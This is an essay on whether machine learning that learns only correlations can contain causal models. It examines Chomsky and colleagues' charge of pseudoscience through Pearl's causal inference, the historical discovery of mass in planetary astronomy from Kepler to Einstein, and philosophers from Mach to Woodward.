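# Can a system that learns only correlations have a causal model? The charge of pseudoscience against machine learning

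## The charge that prediction without explanation is pseudoscience

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer adjusts a general-purpose program until it fits a large collection of examples, so programmers do not need to write rules for the task. Today's chatbots are made this way, and much of their training consists of predicting what comes next in a stretch of text. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such a program can contain knowledge of causes or only a very large record of what tends to appear together.

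*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) is one of the best-known statements of the sceptical answer. Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts are linguists, and Jeffrey Watumull is a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company. The New York Times published their essay on 8 March 2023, a little over three months after the release of ChatGPT. Most of it concerns language and morality, but in a passage on physics they write that some enthusiasts seem proud that their systems can make correct "scientific" predictions about the motion of physical bodies without using Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. They object that "this kind of prediction, even when successful, is pseudoscience."

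Chomsky and colleagues apply the charge about physics to predictions "even when successful," so greater accuracy cannot answer it. The usual complaints about chatbots are about errors, which a better program would not make. For example, in the same essay they expected a program to misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone.

### The apple

Chomsky and colleagues illustrate what they think is missing with an apple held in the hand. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation includes such statements and adds a conjecture about cases beyond the one observed ("Any such object would fall") and a reason ("because of the force of gravity"). They call this a causal explanation, and it implies that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. That implication is a counterfactual, a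 statement of what would have happened in a given case had something been different. Nobody can observe what it describes, since gravity was there and the apple did fall.

They accept both "because of the force of gravity" and "because of the curvature of space-time" as explanations, although in Einstein's theory gravity is not a force. An explanation in their sense can therefore be false, but they require it to commit to some mechanism and so risk being wrong.

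Their example of mere prediction also involves more than prediction. Opening a hand is an action, and knowing what follows an action takes more than knowing what one usually sees next. In *Causal inference in statistics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) makes this distinction precise by sorting concepts according to whether they can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, which is in effect a complete table of how often each combination of values occurs. Correlation can be defined this way, but influence, effect and explanation cannot. Correlation here has the broad sense of any regularity in observed data that lets someone predict one quantity from another, whatever the reason for it.

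Pearl's example is a disease and its symptom. Suppose one person in ten has a certain disease, everyone who has it runs a fever, and nobody else does. Among people without a fever, the probability of the disease is zero. Now suppose doctors give everyone a drug that abolishes fever and does nothing else. No one has a fever any more, but one person in ten is still ill. Pearl writes the first probability as P(disease | no fever) and the second as P(disease | do(no fever)). The "do" marks an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of just observing its value. The table of frequencies gives the first number but not the second, because the same table would result if the fever caused the disease, in which case the drug would cure everyone.

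To get the second number, the doctors need a causal model. A causal model describes which variables depend on which, and how, so the doctors can use it to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them. If the model is detailed enough, they can also use it to answer counterfactual questions about single cases, such as whether this patient would have recovered without the drug.

### The argument in four premises

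Chomsky and colleagues wrote for a newspaper and did not lay out their reasoning step by step. Their argument needs four premises. In these, a "hidden variable" is a quantity, such as mass, that helps produce the data but is not in them.

1. Machine learning only finds correlations in observed data.
2. Correlations do not fix causes or hidden variables.
3. An explanation needs causes or hidden variables.
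4. Prediction without explanation is not science, and passing it off as science is pseudoscience.

If machine learning finds only correlations, and correlations do not determine causes or hidden variables, then machine learning does not identify causes or hidden variables. If explanation requires them, machine learning does not produce explanations either. In that case, its predictions about moving bodies are not science, however accurate they are, and anyone who presents them as science is practicing pseudoscience.

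Premise 1, which the essay states as the claim that machine learning "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws", is empirical. Engineers know how they train a program, but they have to examine it to find out what it contains afterwards. The claim has survived much progress in the field. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends a narrower version of the objection in *LLMs can't jump*. The paper concedes that generative AI has mastered induction, which it glosses as "statistical pattern matching", and is rapidly mastering deduction, the formal derivation of theorems, but it denies that generative AI is capable of abduction, the forming of new explanatory hypotheses. Its test case is general relativity, which Einstein reached with so few relevant observations that, in Zahavy's view, no search for patterns in data could have led there.

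Premise 2 is mathematical. Given the admissible causal models and the observed variables, one can prove whether two different models could yield the same data. Chomsky and colleagues assume the premise, and Pearl states it as a rule that behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption "that is not testable ..." More data of the same kind do not help, because the conclusion stays sensitive to that assumption at any sample size, whereas a statistician's initial guess about an ordinary statistical quantity matters less as the sample grows. Only experimental control can test such a causal assumption.

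Premise 3 is philosophical, since it concerns what ought to count as an explanation. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) respond to the proposal that a language model amounts to a theory of language. They write of artificial neural networks (ANNs), "All ANNs do is predict, and prediction is not explanation." Their example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which used circles stacked on circles to match the paths of the planets fairly well, but was incorrect. The example shows that a theory can predict accurately and still be false, which is a different fault from explaining nothing. *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* makes a more practical case for the premise, using the example of a model that predicts how toxic a drug will be without identifying the biochemical pathway responsible. Such a model may succeed as an AI system and still fail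 as a scientific tool if chemists cannot use it to design a safer drug or understand an unexpected failure.

Premise 4 is mixed. Its first half, that prediction without explanation is not science, is again philosophical. Chomsky and colleagues support it by citing the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists seek "powerful and highly improbable theories" rather than probable ones. A theory that rules out a great deal can fail in many ways, so it is improbable in advance and informative if it holds up. Aristotle's view that apples fall because the earth is their natural place doesn't explain why the earth is their natural place. Einstein's view that mass bends space-time is far less likely on its face, but it explains why apples fall.

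The essay does not supply the second half of premise 4, which is about passing something off as science, but the word "pseudoscience" seems to require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) attributes to many writers the definition that a teaching is pseudoscientific if it is not scientific and its main proponents try to create the impression that it is, though some philosophers use the word more widely. A sailor's rule about red skies predicts the weather without explaining it, and nobody accuses the sailor of pseudoscience. Chomsky and colleagues mention "some machine learning enthusiasts" but do not name or quote any. They come closest to saying that someone has falsely claimed to be doing science when they put "scientific" in quotation marks and write "faux science" in their closing sentence. Whether anyone has made such a claim is an empirical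 question about people rather than programs.

### A camera pointed at the night sky

Suppose a camera on a fixed mount photographs the night sky every minute for years. Each photograph is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Most of the bright dots drift across the grid together, but a few, the planets, move relative to the others from week to week. With a strong enough lens, the photographs also show four faint dots, Jupiter's moons, swinging back and forth beside it. In Newton's theory, Jupiter's mass governs how fast they swing. No pixel records that mass, and the camera cannot intervene by making Jupiter heavier to see what the moons would do.

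An engineer can train a neural network to predict the next photograph from the earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with a number called a weight for the strength of each connection. The photographs enter as numbers, each layer transforms what it receives from the layer before, and the last layer outputs a prediction.

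Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the training procedure for language models, and it carries over to pixels. The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. For each item in the sequence, whether a piece of a word or the brightness of a pixel, the network assigns a probability to every value the item might take, using only the items that came before. The computer then looks up the true value and scores the network by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the network had given to that true value. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/8 costs three. The average over a sequence of T items,

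ℓ = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

is the loss. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would lower the loss, and the computer shifts each weight a little in the better direction. It repeats these steps over the whole body of data.

A program that gives high probabilities to what actually comes next can also store the data in a smaller file. The loss is the average number of bits per item that such a file would need, so prediction and compression are the same task. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, calls training such a predictor a "less interpretable process" and describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from it. An objection to learning by prediction is therefore an objection to the core of the technology.

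The loss compares predicted pixels with recorded pixels and does not include mass. The engineers also do not decide what the layers between input and output will compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early layers in networks trained on pictures may come to detect edges and later layers faces, though no programmer wrote instructions for either. A network trained on the sky might similarly learn a quantity that functions as Jupiter's mass, or it might predict each dot's movement from that dot's past pattern alone, without learning any such quantity.

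The photographs alone may not determine which of these happens, because many settings of the weights can fit the same photographs but give different results for others. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of the generalisations that fit over the rest, and it comes from the design of the network and the training procedure. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023), in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, describe such biases as built-in "priors" that speed up gradual learning from examples, and they deny that children acquire language in this way. The complaint in the newspaper essay is that programs like ChatGPT have too few constraints, so they learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal ease, and can learn that the earth is flat as well as that it is round. Applied to planets, the accusation would be that a network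 learns from a film of planets tracing squares as readily as from a film of the real ones, and so has no grasp of what planets cannot do.

### Three questions in one

The passage about Newton's laws runs together three questions that the camera helps to separate.

One question is whether the data could determine the hidden variable. The answer depends on the photographs and the assumptions used to interpret them, not on the network. Distance, like mass, is not recorded in any pixel. A lamp of power L at distance d has an apparent brightness proportional to L/d², so a lamp four times as powerful and twice as far away looks equally bright in the photograph. Nobody can recover the distance from brightness alone, however good the camera. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Astronomers faced the question of whether mass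 is identifiable from moving dots long before there were computers, and premise 2 gives a general answer to it.

Another question is whether a particular network has found the hidden variable. Even if the photographs are enough to determine Jupiter's mass, a network may have reached its low loss in some other way, and two networks trained on the same photographs may differ. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network or test it on cases unlike its training data, such as a planet with a different mass. Premise 1 is a claim about what all such examinations would show.

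Whether the people who use a network have an explanation is a separate question from whether the network contains one. An astronomer who knows Newton's laws may use a network because it is faster, and still has an explanation whether or not the network does. Some physicists worry about the opposite case, in which the users have no explanation. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. In the excerpt, Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", though he thinks that further tools, perhaps AI themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

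Some evidence suggests that people can learn part of what a network has learned. The same excerpt describes work in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters solve puzzles built around concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess program. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the program's moves, but it was hard to judge how completely. Chomsky and colleagues do not separate the program from its users. Their phrase "without making use of explanations" describes how the program predicts, while "pseudoscience" is a judgement on what people do with the program.

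## How mass entered the theory of planetary motion, 1609 to 1859

Ptolemy, an astronomer in second-century Alexandria, described each planet as riding on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle, the deferent. With suitable sizes and speeds, the two circles reproduce the backward loops that planets seem to make against the stars. If the fit is poor, an astronomer can put another circle on the small one, and another on that. In modern notation, a point carried by n circles has the position

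z(t) = c₁e^(iω₁t) + c₂e^(iω₂t) + … + cₙe^(iωₙt),

where z is a complex number standing for a place in a plane, the size of each c is the radius of a circle, and each ω is the rate at which that circle turns. When the rates are whole-number multiples of one basic rate, mathematicians call the sum a Fourier series. Geremia, in *Ptolemy reduces to Kepler as Epicycles → ∞?*, a thread on a physics forum, reports the consequence, which the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson had pointed out: a finite number of circles can follow any continuous periodic path as closely as one likes. An ellipse with half-axes a and b needs only two circles, with radii (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, turning in opposite directions, though it takes more to match a planet's changing speed along it.

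Enough circles will also trace a square, so if an astronomer may add them freely, a good fit does not show what planets cannot do. Ptolemy's system was less flexible because he committed to a particular arrangement, and Galileo's discovery of the phases of Venus was decisive evidence against it. *Teaching and Fourier Series* (2022), a blog post, finds "nothing so very wrong with epicycles" as a description of an orbit, but when the two predict equally well it prefers the ellipse, because an ellipse is more compact and gives more physical understanding.

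### Kepler's compact description

Johannes Kepler published two laws of planetary motion in 1609 and a third in 1619. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. In the third law, the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its mean distance a from the Sun, so a³/T² is the same for every planet.

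Isaac Newton tabulated the evidence for Kepler's third law in *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* (the *Principia*), first published in 1687. The table below takes its numbers from the *Principia*, with the Earth's distance from the Sun as the unit of distance. The last column uses only the periods and the third law.

| Planet | Period in days | Distance, from Kepler's observations | Distance, from the period |
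|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 87.97 | 0.3881 | 0.3871 |
| Venus | 224.62 | 0.7240 | 0.7233 |
| Earth | 365.26 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 686.98 | 1.5235 | 1.5237 |
| Jupiter | 4,332.51 | 5.1965 | 5.2010 |
| Saturn | 10,759.28 | 9.5100 | 9.5401 |

Mass does not appear in any of Kepler's three laws, though he speculated about something like it in the introduction to his 1609 book. He supposed that two stones far from any third body would come together, each moving a distance proportional to the other's bulk. He thought that if nothing held the Earth and the Moon in their courses, and both were equally dense, the Moon would cover about 53/54 of the distance between them and the Earth would cover the rest. He could not calculate an orbit from this idea.

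Kepler's laws still had rivals when Newton began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* lists seven schemes for calculating planetary orbits that Newton knew, all about equally accurate, and only two of them used Kepler's rule of equal areas. It was also hard to establish that the orbits were ellipses, since the orbit of Mars is only 0.4 per cent narrower than it is long. Astronomers thus had several compact descriptions of the same planetary motions and could not choose between them by how well they fit the observations.

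### From a constant to a mass

Newton's theory turns the constant in Kepler's third law into a property of the body at the centre. The derivation is short for a circular orbit. A planet of mass m on a circle of radius r covers 2πr in each period T, so its speed is v = 2πr/T. Motion in a circle requires an acceleration towards the centre of v²/r, which equals 4π²r/T². By Newton's second law, the force on the planet is its mass times that acceleration. By his law of gravity, a central body of mass M pulls the planet with a force GMm/r², where G is a constant of nature. Setting the two equal gives

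GMm/r² = 4π²mr/T², and therefore r³/T² = GM/4π².

The right-hand side contains nothing about the planet, which is why all the planets share one value. It also gives a recipe for weighing the Sun, up to the factor G. The Earth's orbit has a radius of 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres and a period of 3.156 × 10⁷ seconds, so for the Sun

GM = 4π² × (1.496 × 10¹¹)³ / (3.156 × 10⁷)² ≈ 1.327 × 10²⁰ m³/s².

The same calculation works for Jupiter, using the orbit of Callisto, the outermost of the four moons that Galileo saw. Callisto orbits at a distance of 1.883 × 10⁹ metres in 1.442 × 10⁶ seconds, or 16.7 days, which gives GM ≈ 1.268 × 10¹⁷ m³/s² for Jupiter. Dividing this by the Sun's GM cancels G, and Jupiter's mass is therefore 1/1047 of the Sun's.

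In the last edition of the *Principia*, Newton gives Jupiter's mass as 1/1067 of the Sun's. He needed no distance in miles or metres, because the ratio depends only on relative distances and periods. He compared Venus, which circles the Sun in 224 days and 16¾ hours, with Jupiter's moon Callisto, whose greatest distance from Jupiter he took to span 8 minutes 16 seconds of arc as seen from the Sun. The modern angle is about three seconds larger. Because the calculation cubes the distance, that small difference accounts for nearly all of the 2 per cent error in his result.

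Newton's figure for the Earth's mass as a fraction of the Sun's, 1/169,282, was about twice the modern one. To compare the Moon's orbit with a planet's, he had to know the Sun's distance in Earth radii, which astronomers express as an angle called the solar parallax. He used 10.5 seconds of arc, where the modern value is 8.8, and warned that the calculated mass of the Earth would change with the cube of the parallax. His error in the parallax inflated the mass by about 70 per cent.

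The camera described in the previous section could record all the data needed for Jupiter, which are only angles and times. Jupiter's mass as a fraction of the Sun's is therefore identifiable from moving dots if we assume Newton's laws. Without those laws, the photographs yield one constant for the planets and another for Jupiter's moons, but no reason to connect either with anything else.

Newton used the timing of Callisto's orbit to work out Jupiter's mass, and from that mass he calculated that Jupiter pulls Saturn with 1/211 of the Sun's force when it passes between them. Observations of Callisto thus led to a prediction about Saturn, whose deviations Newton said were large enough to puzzle astronomers. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, astronomers realised by the early 1720s that the main irregularity in the two planets' motions had a much longer period than Newton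 had given.

The masses also helped to settle whether the Earth circles the Sun. In the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. The relative positions of the Sun, the Earth and the planets are the same in this system as in that of Copernicus, so a record of those positions cannot show which system is right. Newton used the masses to calculate the centre of gravity of the whole system, and found that the Sun never strays much more than its own diameter from it, whereas the Earth travels round it every year. Schliesser writes in *Newton's Principia* that Newton "decisively settled" the status of the Copernican hypothesis.

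### Why a planet's path does not reveal its own mass

The planet's mass m appears on both sides of the equation for its orbit and cancels. A cork ball at Jupiter's distance from the Sun would take only about two days longer than Jupiter to complete an orbit of nearly twelve years. Jupiter's mass makes this small difference because Jupiter also pulls the Sun towards itself, so the exact formula has M + m where the simple one has only the Sun's mass, M.

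The cancellation is a fact about nature that could have been otherwise. On one side of the equation, m measures how strongly gravity pulls the planet, and on the other it measures how hard the planet is to accelerate. To test whether the two always agree, Newton hung two equal wooden boxes on threads 11 feet long, filled one with wood and the other with the same weight of gold, and let them swing side by side. The boxes swung in time with each other. He repeated the trial with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat, and wrote that he would have noticed a difference of one part in a thousand.

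Newton found a second test in the orbits of Jupiter's moons. If the Sun accelerated the moons a thousandth more or less than it did Jupiter, their orbits would be off-centre by a fifth of Callisto's distance from the planet. Astronomers observed no such offset.

A planet with moons is therefore much easier to weigh than one without. Somerville explains in *Mechanism of the heavens* that astronomers weigh a moonless planet by the irregularities it causes in the motions of the Earth and the other planets. Nothing orbited the Moon either, so Newton tried to weigh it from its effect on the tides. He estimated that the Moon's tidal force was about 4.5 times the Sun's, more than double the correct ratio.

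Astronomers could estimate Jupiter's mass in two ways, and for a time the results differed. According to Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian of science, irregularities in Saturn's motion had given a lower mass than other evidence did. This raised the possibility that gravity does not act in exact proportion to mass. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel repeated Newton's pendulum test with much greater precision and found no difference between materials. Because astronomers had two ways to estimate the same hidden variable, they could discover that something was wrong, which they could not have done by fitting a single orbit.

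### Cavendish separates G from M

Every calculation so far has given the product GM. If G were twice as large and every body in the solar system had half its mass, each acceleration GM/r² would be the same, so every planet, moon and comet would follow the same path. Observations of orbits can therefore determine the ratios of the masses but not their absolute values.

Fixing the scale requires measuring the pull of a body of known mass. Newton thought the attraction between ordinary objects was far too weak to sense, and he could only guess at the Earth's density. Surface rocks are about twice as dense as water and rocks in mines up to five times as dense, so he guessed that the Earth as a whole was five or six times as dense as water.

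Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls in 1798 with an apparatus that John Michell had designed. He hung a six-foot wooden rod from a thin wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and placed a lead ball of about 158 kilograms near each small one. The large balls attracted the small ones and twisted the wire. Cavendish then moved the large balls to the opposite sides and measured how far the rod swung. The force was about one fifty-millionth of a small ball's weight. He compared this force with the ball's weight, which is the pull of the whole Earth on it, and concluded that the Earth is 5.48 times as dense as water. The modern figure is 5.51.

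Cavendish stated his result as a density, but it is equivalent to a value of G, for which the modern figure is 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹ in metres, kilograms and seconds. Dividing the products above by G gives 1.99 × 10³⁰ kilograms for the Sun and 1.90 × 10²⁷ for Jupiter. Cavendish obtained the missing value of G by intervening, since he chose the attracting masses and where to put them.

### How much Newton took from experiments

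Well before Cavendish, the theory depended on experiments in which people swung, dropped and collided objects. Newton's evidence for his third law, that two bodies act on each other with equal and opposite forces, included collision experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strongest evidence at the time for the first two laws was the agreement between two kinds of pendulum. Christiaan Huygens, the leading physicist on the Continent, had measured the strength of gravity with an ordinary pendulum and with one whose bob moves in a circle, and the results matched to four significant figures.

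Newton also relied on pendulum measurements when he compared the Moon with a falling stone. The Moon's path curves away from a straight line by about 15 1/12 Paris feet, or 4.9 metres, in one minute. The Moon is 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, so if the force on it follows an inverse-square law, the force at the ground is 60² times as strong, and a body there should fall 60² times as far in a minute. Since the distance fallen grows as the square of the time, the body should fall 15 1/12 feet in one second. Huygens's pendulum measurements implied the same distance to within a small fraction of an inch. Newton concluded that the force on the Moon is ordinary weight. He argued that if weight were a separate force acting in addition, stones would fall twice as far.

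Newton used his experiments on falling bodies to argue against René Descartes's theory that a whirling fluid carries the planets round. A feather and a piece of gold fall together in a vessel from which a pump has removed the air, so he inferred that bodies in empty space meet no resistance. He also timed balls sinking through water and falling inside the dome of St Paul's Cathedral to measure how fluids resist motion. Comets cross the planets' paths in all directions, some against the supposed current, and show no sign of the slowing that such a fluid would cause.

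Newton needed experiments as well as the lights in the sky to arrive at mass. The experiments gave him laws of motion, which he extended to the heavens by the rule that the same effects should be assigned the same causes as far as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the inference from same effect to same cause "notoriously invalid" as logic, and Newton treated its results as provisional. His editor, Roger Cotes, pointed out that Newton had assumed that Jupiter and the Sun act on each other directly. If an unseen medium pushed Jupiter towards the Sun, the medium might take up the reaction, and the Sun need not move at all.

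The same approach failed when Newton applied it to fluids, although he had far more control over the conditions. He supposed that resistance is a sum of separate contributions, each growing with a different power of the speed, and that one of them comes purely from the fluid's inertia. No such sum fitted his pendulum data. Physicists later found that inertia and viscosity act together, so the term he attributed to inertia did not measure a separate cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the outcome as "merely a curve-fit".

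### Leibniz's complaint about an occult quality

Newton could say how strongly the Sun pulls the Earth but not how it does so across empty space. Huygens called the principle of attraction absurd. A French reviewer praised the *Principia* as mechanics and asked Newton to supply a physics to match. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made the objection most forcefully, in letters of 1715 and 1716 to Samuel Clarke, a theologian and ally of Newton. In his fifth paper (The Newton Project edition), Leibniz argues that a body can act on another only through some intelligible means. Without such means, he argues, attraction would be a perpetual miracle or "a Scholastick occult Quality", one of the hidden powers medieval philosophers used to explain whatever a thing was seen to do.

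Newton answered publicly in the second edition of the *Principia*, in 1713. He wrote that he had not been able to deduce the reason for gravity's properties from the phenomena, and added, "I do not feign hypotheses" (*hypotheses non fingo*). For him, it was enough that gravity exists, acts according to the stated laws and is sufficient to explain the motions of the heavens and the sea. In a draft letter from about 1712, also published by The Newton Project, he compares the theory to understanding how the wheels of a clock depend on one another without knowing why the weight that drives them is heavy. In *Dr. Clarke's Fifth Reply*, Clarke says that attraction names only the effect and its laws, whatever the cause may be, and asks whether a manifest quality becomes occult because nobody has yet discovered its cause.

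Clarke's defence concedes a good deal by presenting the law of gravity as a summary of how bodies move, which is close to what Chomsky and colleagues call prediction without explanation. Unlike Leibniz, however, they count gravity as an explanation. Even without a mechanism, Newton's theory implies that if Jupiter were four times as heavy, a moon at Callisto's distance would orbit in half the time, and that if the Sun vanished, the planets would move off in straight lines. Epicycles fitted to the same orbits imply neither result. Newton therefore had a causal model in the sense introduced earlier, although he could not say what carries the force.

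Leibniz proposed a mechanism, a fluid vortex compatible with an inverse-square law, but vortices were hard to reconcile with the motion of comets. Newton shared some of the unease. He called the idea of matter acting at a distance with nothing in between "so great an absurdity" that no competent thinker could accept it.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Once astronomers trusted the inverse-square law of gravity, they could treat any remaining error in a prediction as a clue that something was missing, though the error alone did not show what. In the 1740s, the theory seemed to predict that the ellipse of the Moon's orbit should turn only about half as fast as it does. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut first proposed adding a term to the law that would fall off as 1/r⁴. He then carried out the original calculation more completely and found that the inverse-square law gave the right rate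 without the extra term.

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from its predicted positions by as much as two minutes of arc, about a fifteenth of the Moon's width. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and used the deviations to calculate where that planet must be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune within one degree of it.

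Le Verrier predicted Neptune's direction much more accurately than its distance or mass. He put the planet 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when the true figure is 30, and gave it a mass of about 1/9,300 of the Sun's, roughly double the real one. The two errors largely offset each other, because over the years his data covered, a heavier planet farther out would have disturbed Uranus in much the same way as a lighter one nearer in. Seventeen days after Galle's observation, William Lassell found Neptune's moon Triton, and astronomers could then calculate the planet's mass from the moon's orbit, as Newton had done for Jupiter.

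In 1859, Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The long axis of its orbit slowly turns, and the pull of the known planets left 38 seconds of arc per century of this turning unexplained (the modern figure is 43). He proposed an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported that he had already seen a round black spot cross the Sun's face, and Le Verrier accepted this as the planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

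Others adjusted the law of gravity instead. Newton had proved that a nearly circular orbit keeps its orientation only if the force is exactly inverse-square, so a small rotation could mean that the exponent differs slightly from 2. In 1894, the American astronomer Asaph Hall calculated that an exponent of 2.00000016 would account for the unexplained rotation of Mercury's orbit. Better calculations of the Moon's motion later ruled this out.

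The evidence for Vulcan was of the same kind as the evidence for Neptune, and in both cases the inference took Newton's law as given. For Mercury, the law itself was at fault. Albert Einstein showed in November 1915 that in general relativity, his new theory of gravity, an orbit turns in each revolution by an angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where c is the speed of light, a is the orbit's mean distance and e measures how far it departs from a circle. With the Sun's GM of 1.327 × 10²⁰ and Mercury's orbit, this comes to 43 seconds of arc per century. Astronomers and physicists had measured every quantity in the formula before 1915, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

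## Attempts to do physics without hidden causes, 1883 to 1997

In 1883, while some astronomers were still searching for Vulcan, the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach published a critical history of mechanics. He wanted to keep Newton's equations but drop the idea that forces and masses are hidden things behind the motions. Over the next century, other scientists and philosophers argued that physics can do without causes, without hidden variables, or without explanations. Their arguments bear on premise 3 of the case against machine learning, that an explanation needs causes or hidden variables, and on whether science needs explanations.

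### Mach's definition of mass

Newton had defined mass as a body's quantity of matter, which he measured by its density and volume together. Mach objected that this is circular, because density is itself mass divided by volume. Van Fraassen (2011), in *Logic and the Philosophy of Science*, quotes the definition that Mach offered instead: two bodies have equal mass if, when they act on each other, they produce "equal and opposite accelerations". For unequal bodies, the ratio of the masses is the inverse ratio of the accelerations, with a minus sign because the accelerations point in opposite directions:

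m_B/m_A = −a_A/a_B.

Suppose a spring pushes two carts apart on a smooth track. While it pushes, cart A accelerates to the left at 6 m/s² and cart B to the right at 2 m/s², so B has three times the mass of A. In a second trial, B accelerates at 4 m/s² and a new cart C at 2 m/s², so C has twice the mass of B. C should then have six times the mass of A, and if a third trial pairs A with C, A should accelerate six times as fast as C. Logic does not guarantee this result, and Mach thought we could learn it only from experience.

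A physicist can carry out the whole procedure with a ruler and a clock. Mach concluded that people may go on speaking of attraction without thinking of "any hidden causes of the motions produced" (quoted in Dale 2018, *Operationalism Meets Modal Logic*). He also wrote that his concept of mass involved no theory, but van Fraassen points out that the procedure measures mass only if Newton's third law is correct.

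Mach's definition also requires somebody to bring two bodies together, away from all others, and let them interact. A record of how bodies have moved may contain no such interaction. According to van Fraassen, physicists who want every body to have a mass, including bodies that never meet, need a counterfactual claim about what would happen under conditions that may never occur. Mach therefore replaced a hidden variable with a set of possible interventions and their outcomes, rather than reducing mass to correlation. By his standard, a perfect predictor of the sky can do without a hidden substance called mass, but it must give the right accelerations for pairs of bodies that have never come near each other.

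### Pearson's proposal to replace cause by correlation

The English statistician Karl Pearson, who gave the correlation coefficient its modern form, went further than Mach. In *The Grammar of Science*, Pearson (1900) treats the law of gravitation as a brief description that Newton invented for the sequence of sense impressions we call planetary motion, not as a rule that governs the planets. The third edition (1911) added a chapter on the insufficiency of causation, in which he argued that no two things in experience are perfectly linked and hardly any are perfectly independent, so scientists should measure how closely things vary together. Causation would then be an idealised extreme on a scale of correlation.

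In Pearson's view, prediction from regularities is all that science has ever done, and a perfect predictor of the sky would complete astronomy if its description were brief enough. A network with billions of weights is too long a description to meet that condition.

Pearson's proposal leaves out a distinction he drew in his own work, between correlations that reflect a real connection between two measurements and those produced by mixing groups. In 1899, he and his colleagues reported measurements of skulls from the Paris catacombs. Length and breadth had almost no correlation among the men's skulls alone or among the women's. When the researchers pooled the two groups, the correlation rose to about 0.2, because men's skulls are on average both longer and broader. The pooled correlation is useful for prediction, since a long skull of unknown sex is more likely to be a broad one. Yet Pearson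 called such correlations "spurious", a judgment that can't be made from the coefficient alone.

### Whether gravity is a causal notion

In *On the Notion of Cause* (1912), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argues that physics has stopped looking for causes because "there are no such things". He writes that the law of causality, like the monarchy, survives only because people wrongly suppose that it does no harm.

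His main example is gravitational astronomy. In modern notation, Newton's laws give the acceleration of each body i in a system as

d²xᵢ/dt² = Σ Gmⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)/|xⱼ − xᵢ|³,

where each x is a position and the sum runs over all the other bodies j. From the positions and velocities at one moment, an astronomer can calculate the positions at any other moment. The calculation works equally well backwards, so tomorrow's positions determine today's as strictly as today's determine tomorrow's. People ordinarily think of a cause as an earlier event that brings about a later one, and nothing in the equation answers to that description. Russell concluded that where bodies attract one another there is only a formula.

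If Russell is right, the phrase "causal model of gravity" is a mistake when "cause" has its ordinary meaning, and critics cannot fault a neural network for lacking causes that Newton's theory also lacks. Chomsky and colleagues accept "because of the force of gravity" as an explanation of why the apple falls, but this would be a loose way of citing an equation. Russell removed causes from astronomy, but the equation still contains a hidden variable, the masses mⱼ, so his argument defeats only half of premise 3. A program that predicted the sky from past patterns, without anything that functioned as mass, would still lack part of the formula.

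The philosopher James Woodward gives the best-known reply in *Making Things Happen* (2003), although he was not writing mainly about gravity. On his account, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Newton's equation for a circular orbit, r³/T² = GM/4π², can be solved for either Jupiter's mass M or the period T of one of its moons. Making Jupiter four times as heavy would halve the period of a moon orbiting at the same distance, but if engineers used rockets to drive the moon round in half the time, Jupiter would be no heavier. Jupiter's mass is therefore a cause of the moon's period, and the period is not a cause of the mass. On this account, the phrase "causal model of gravity" is legitimate and refers to what Newton's theory implies about the effects of such interventions.

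Woodward requires only that there be a definite answer to what the intervention alone would do, so it doesn't matter to his account that nobody can make Jupiter heavier. Any body large enough to do so would also disturb the moon as it approached, but an astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate that disturbance and subtract it.

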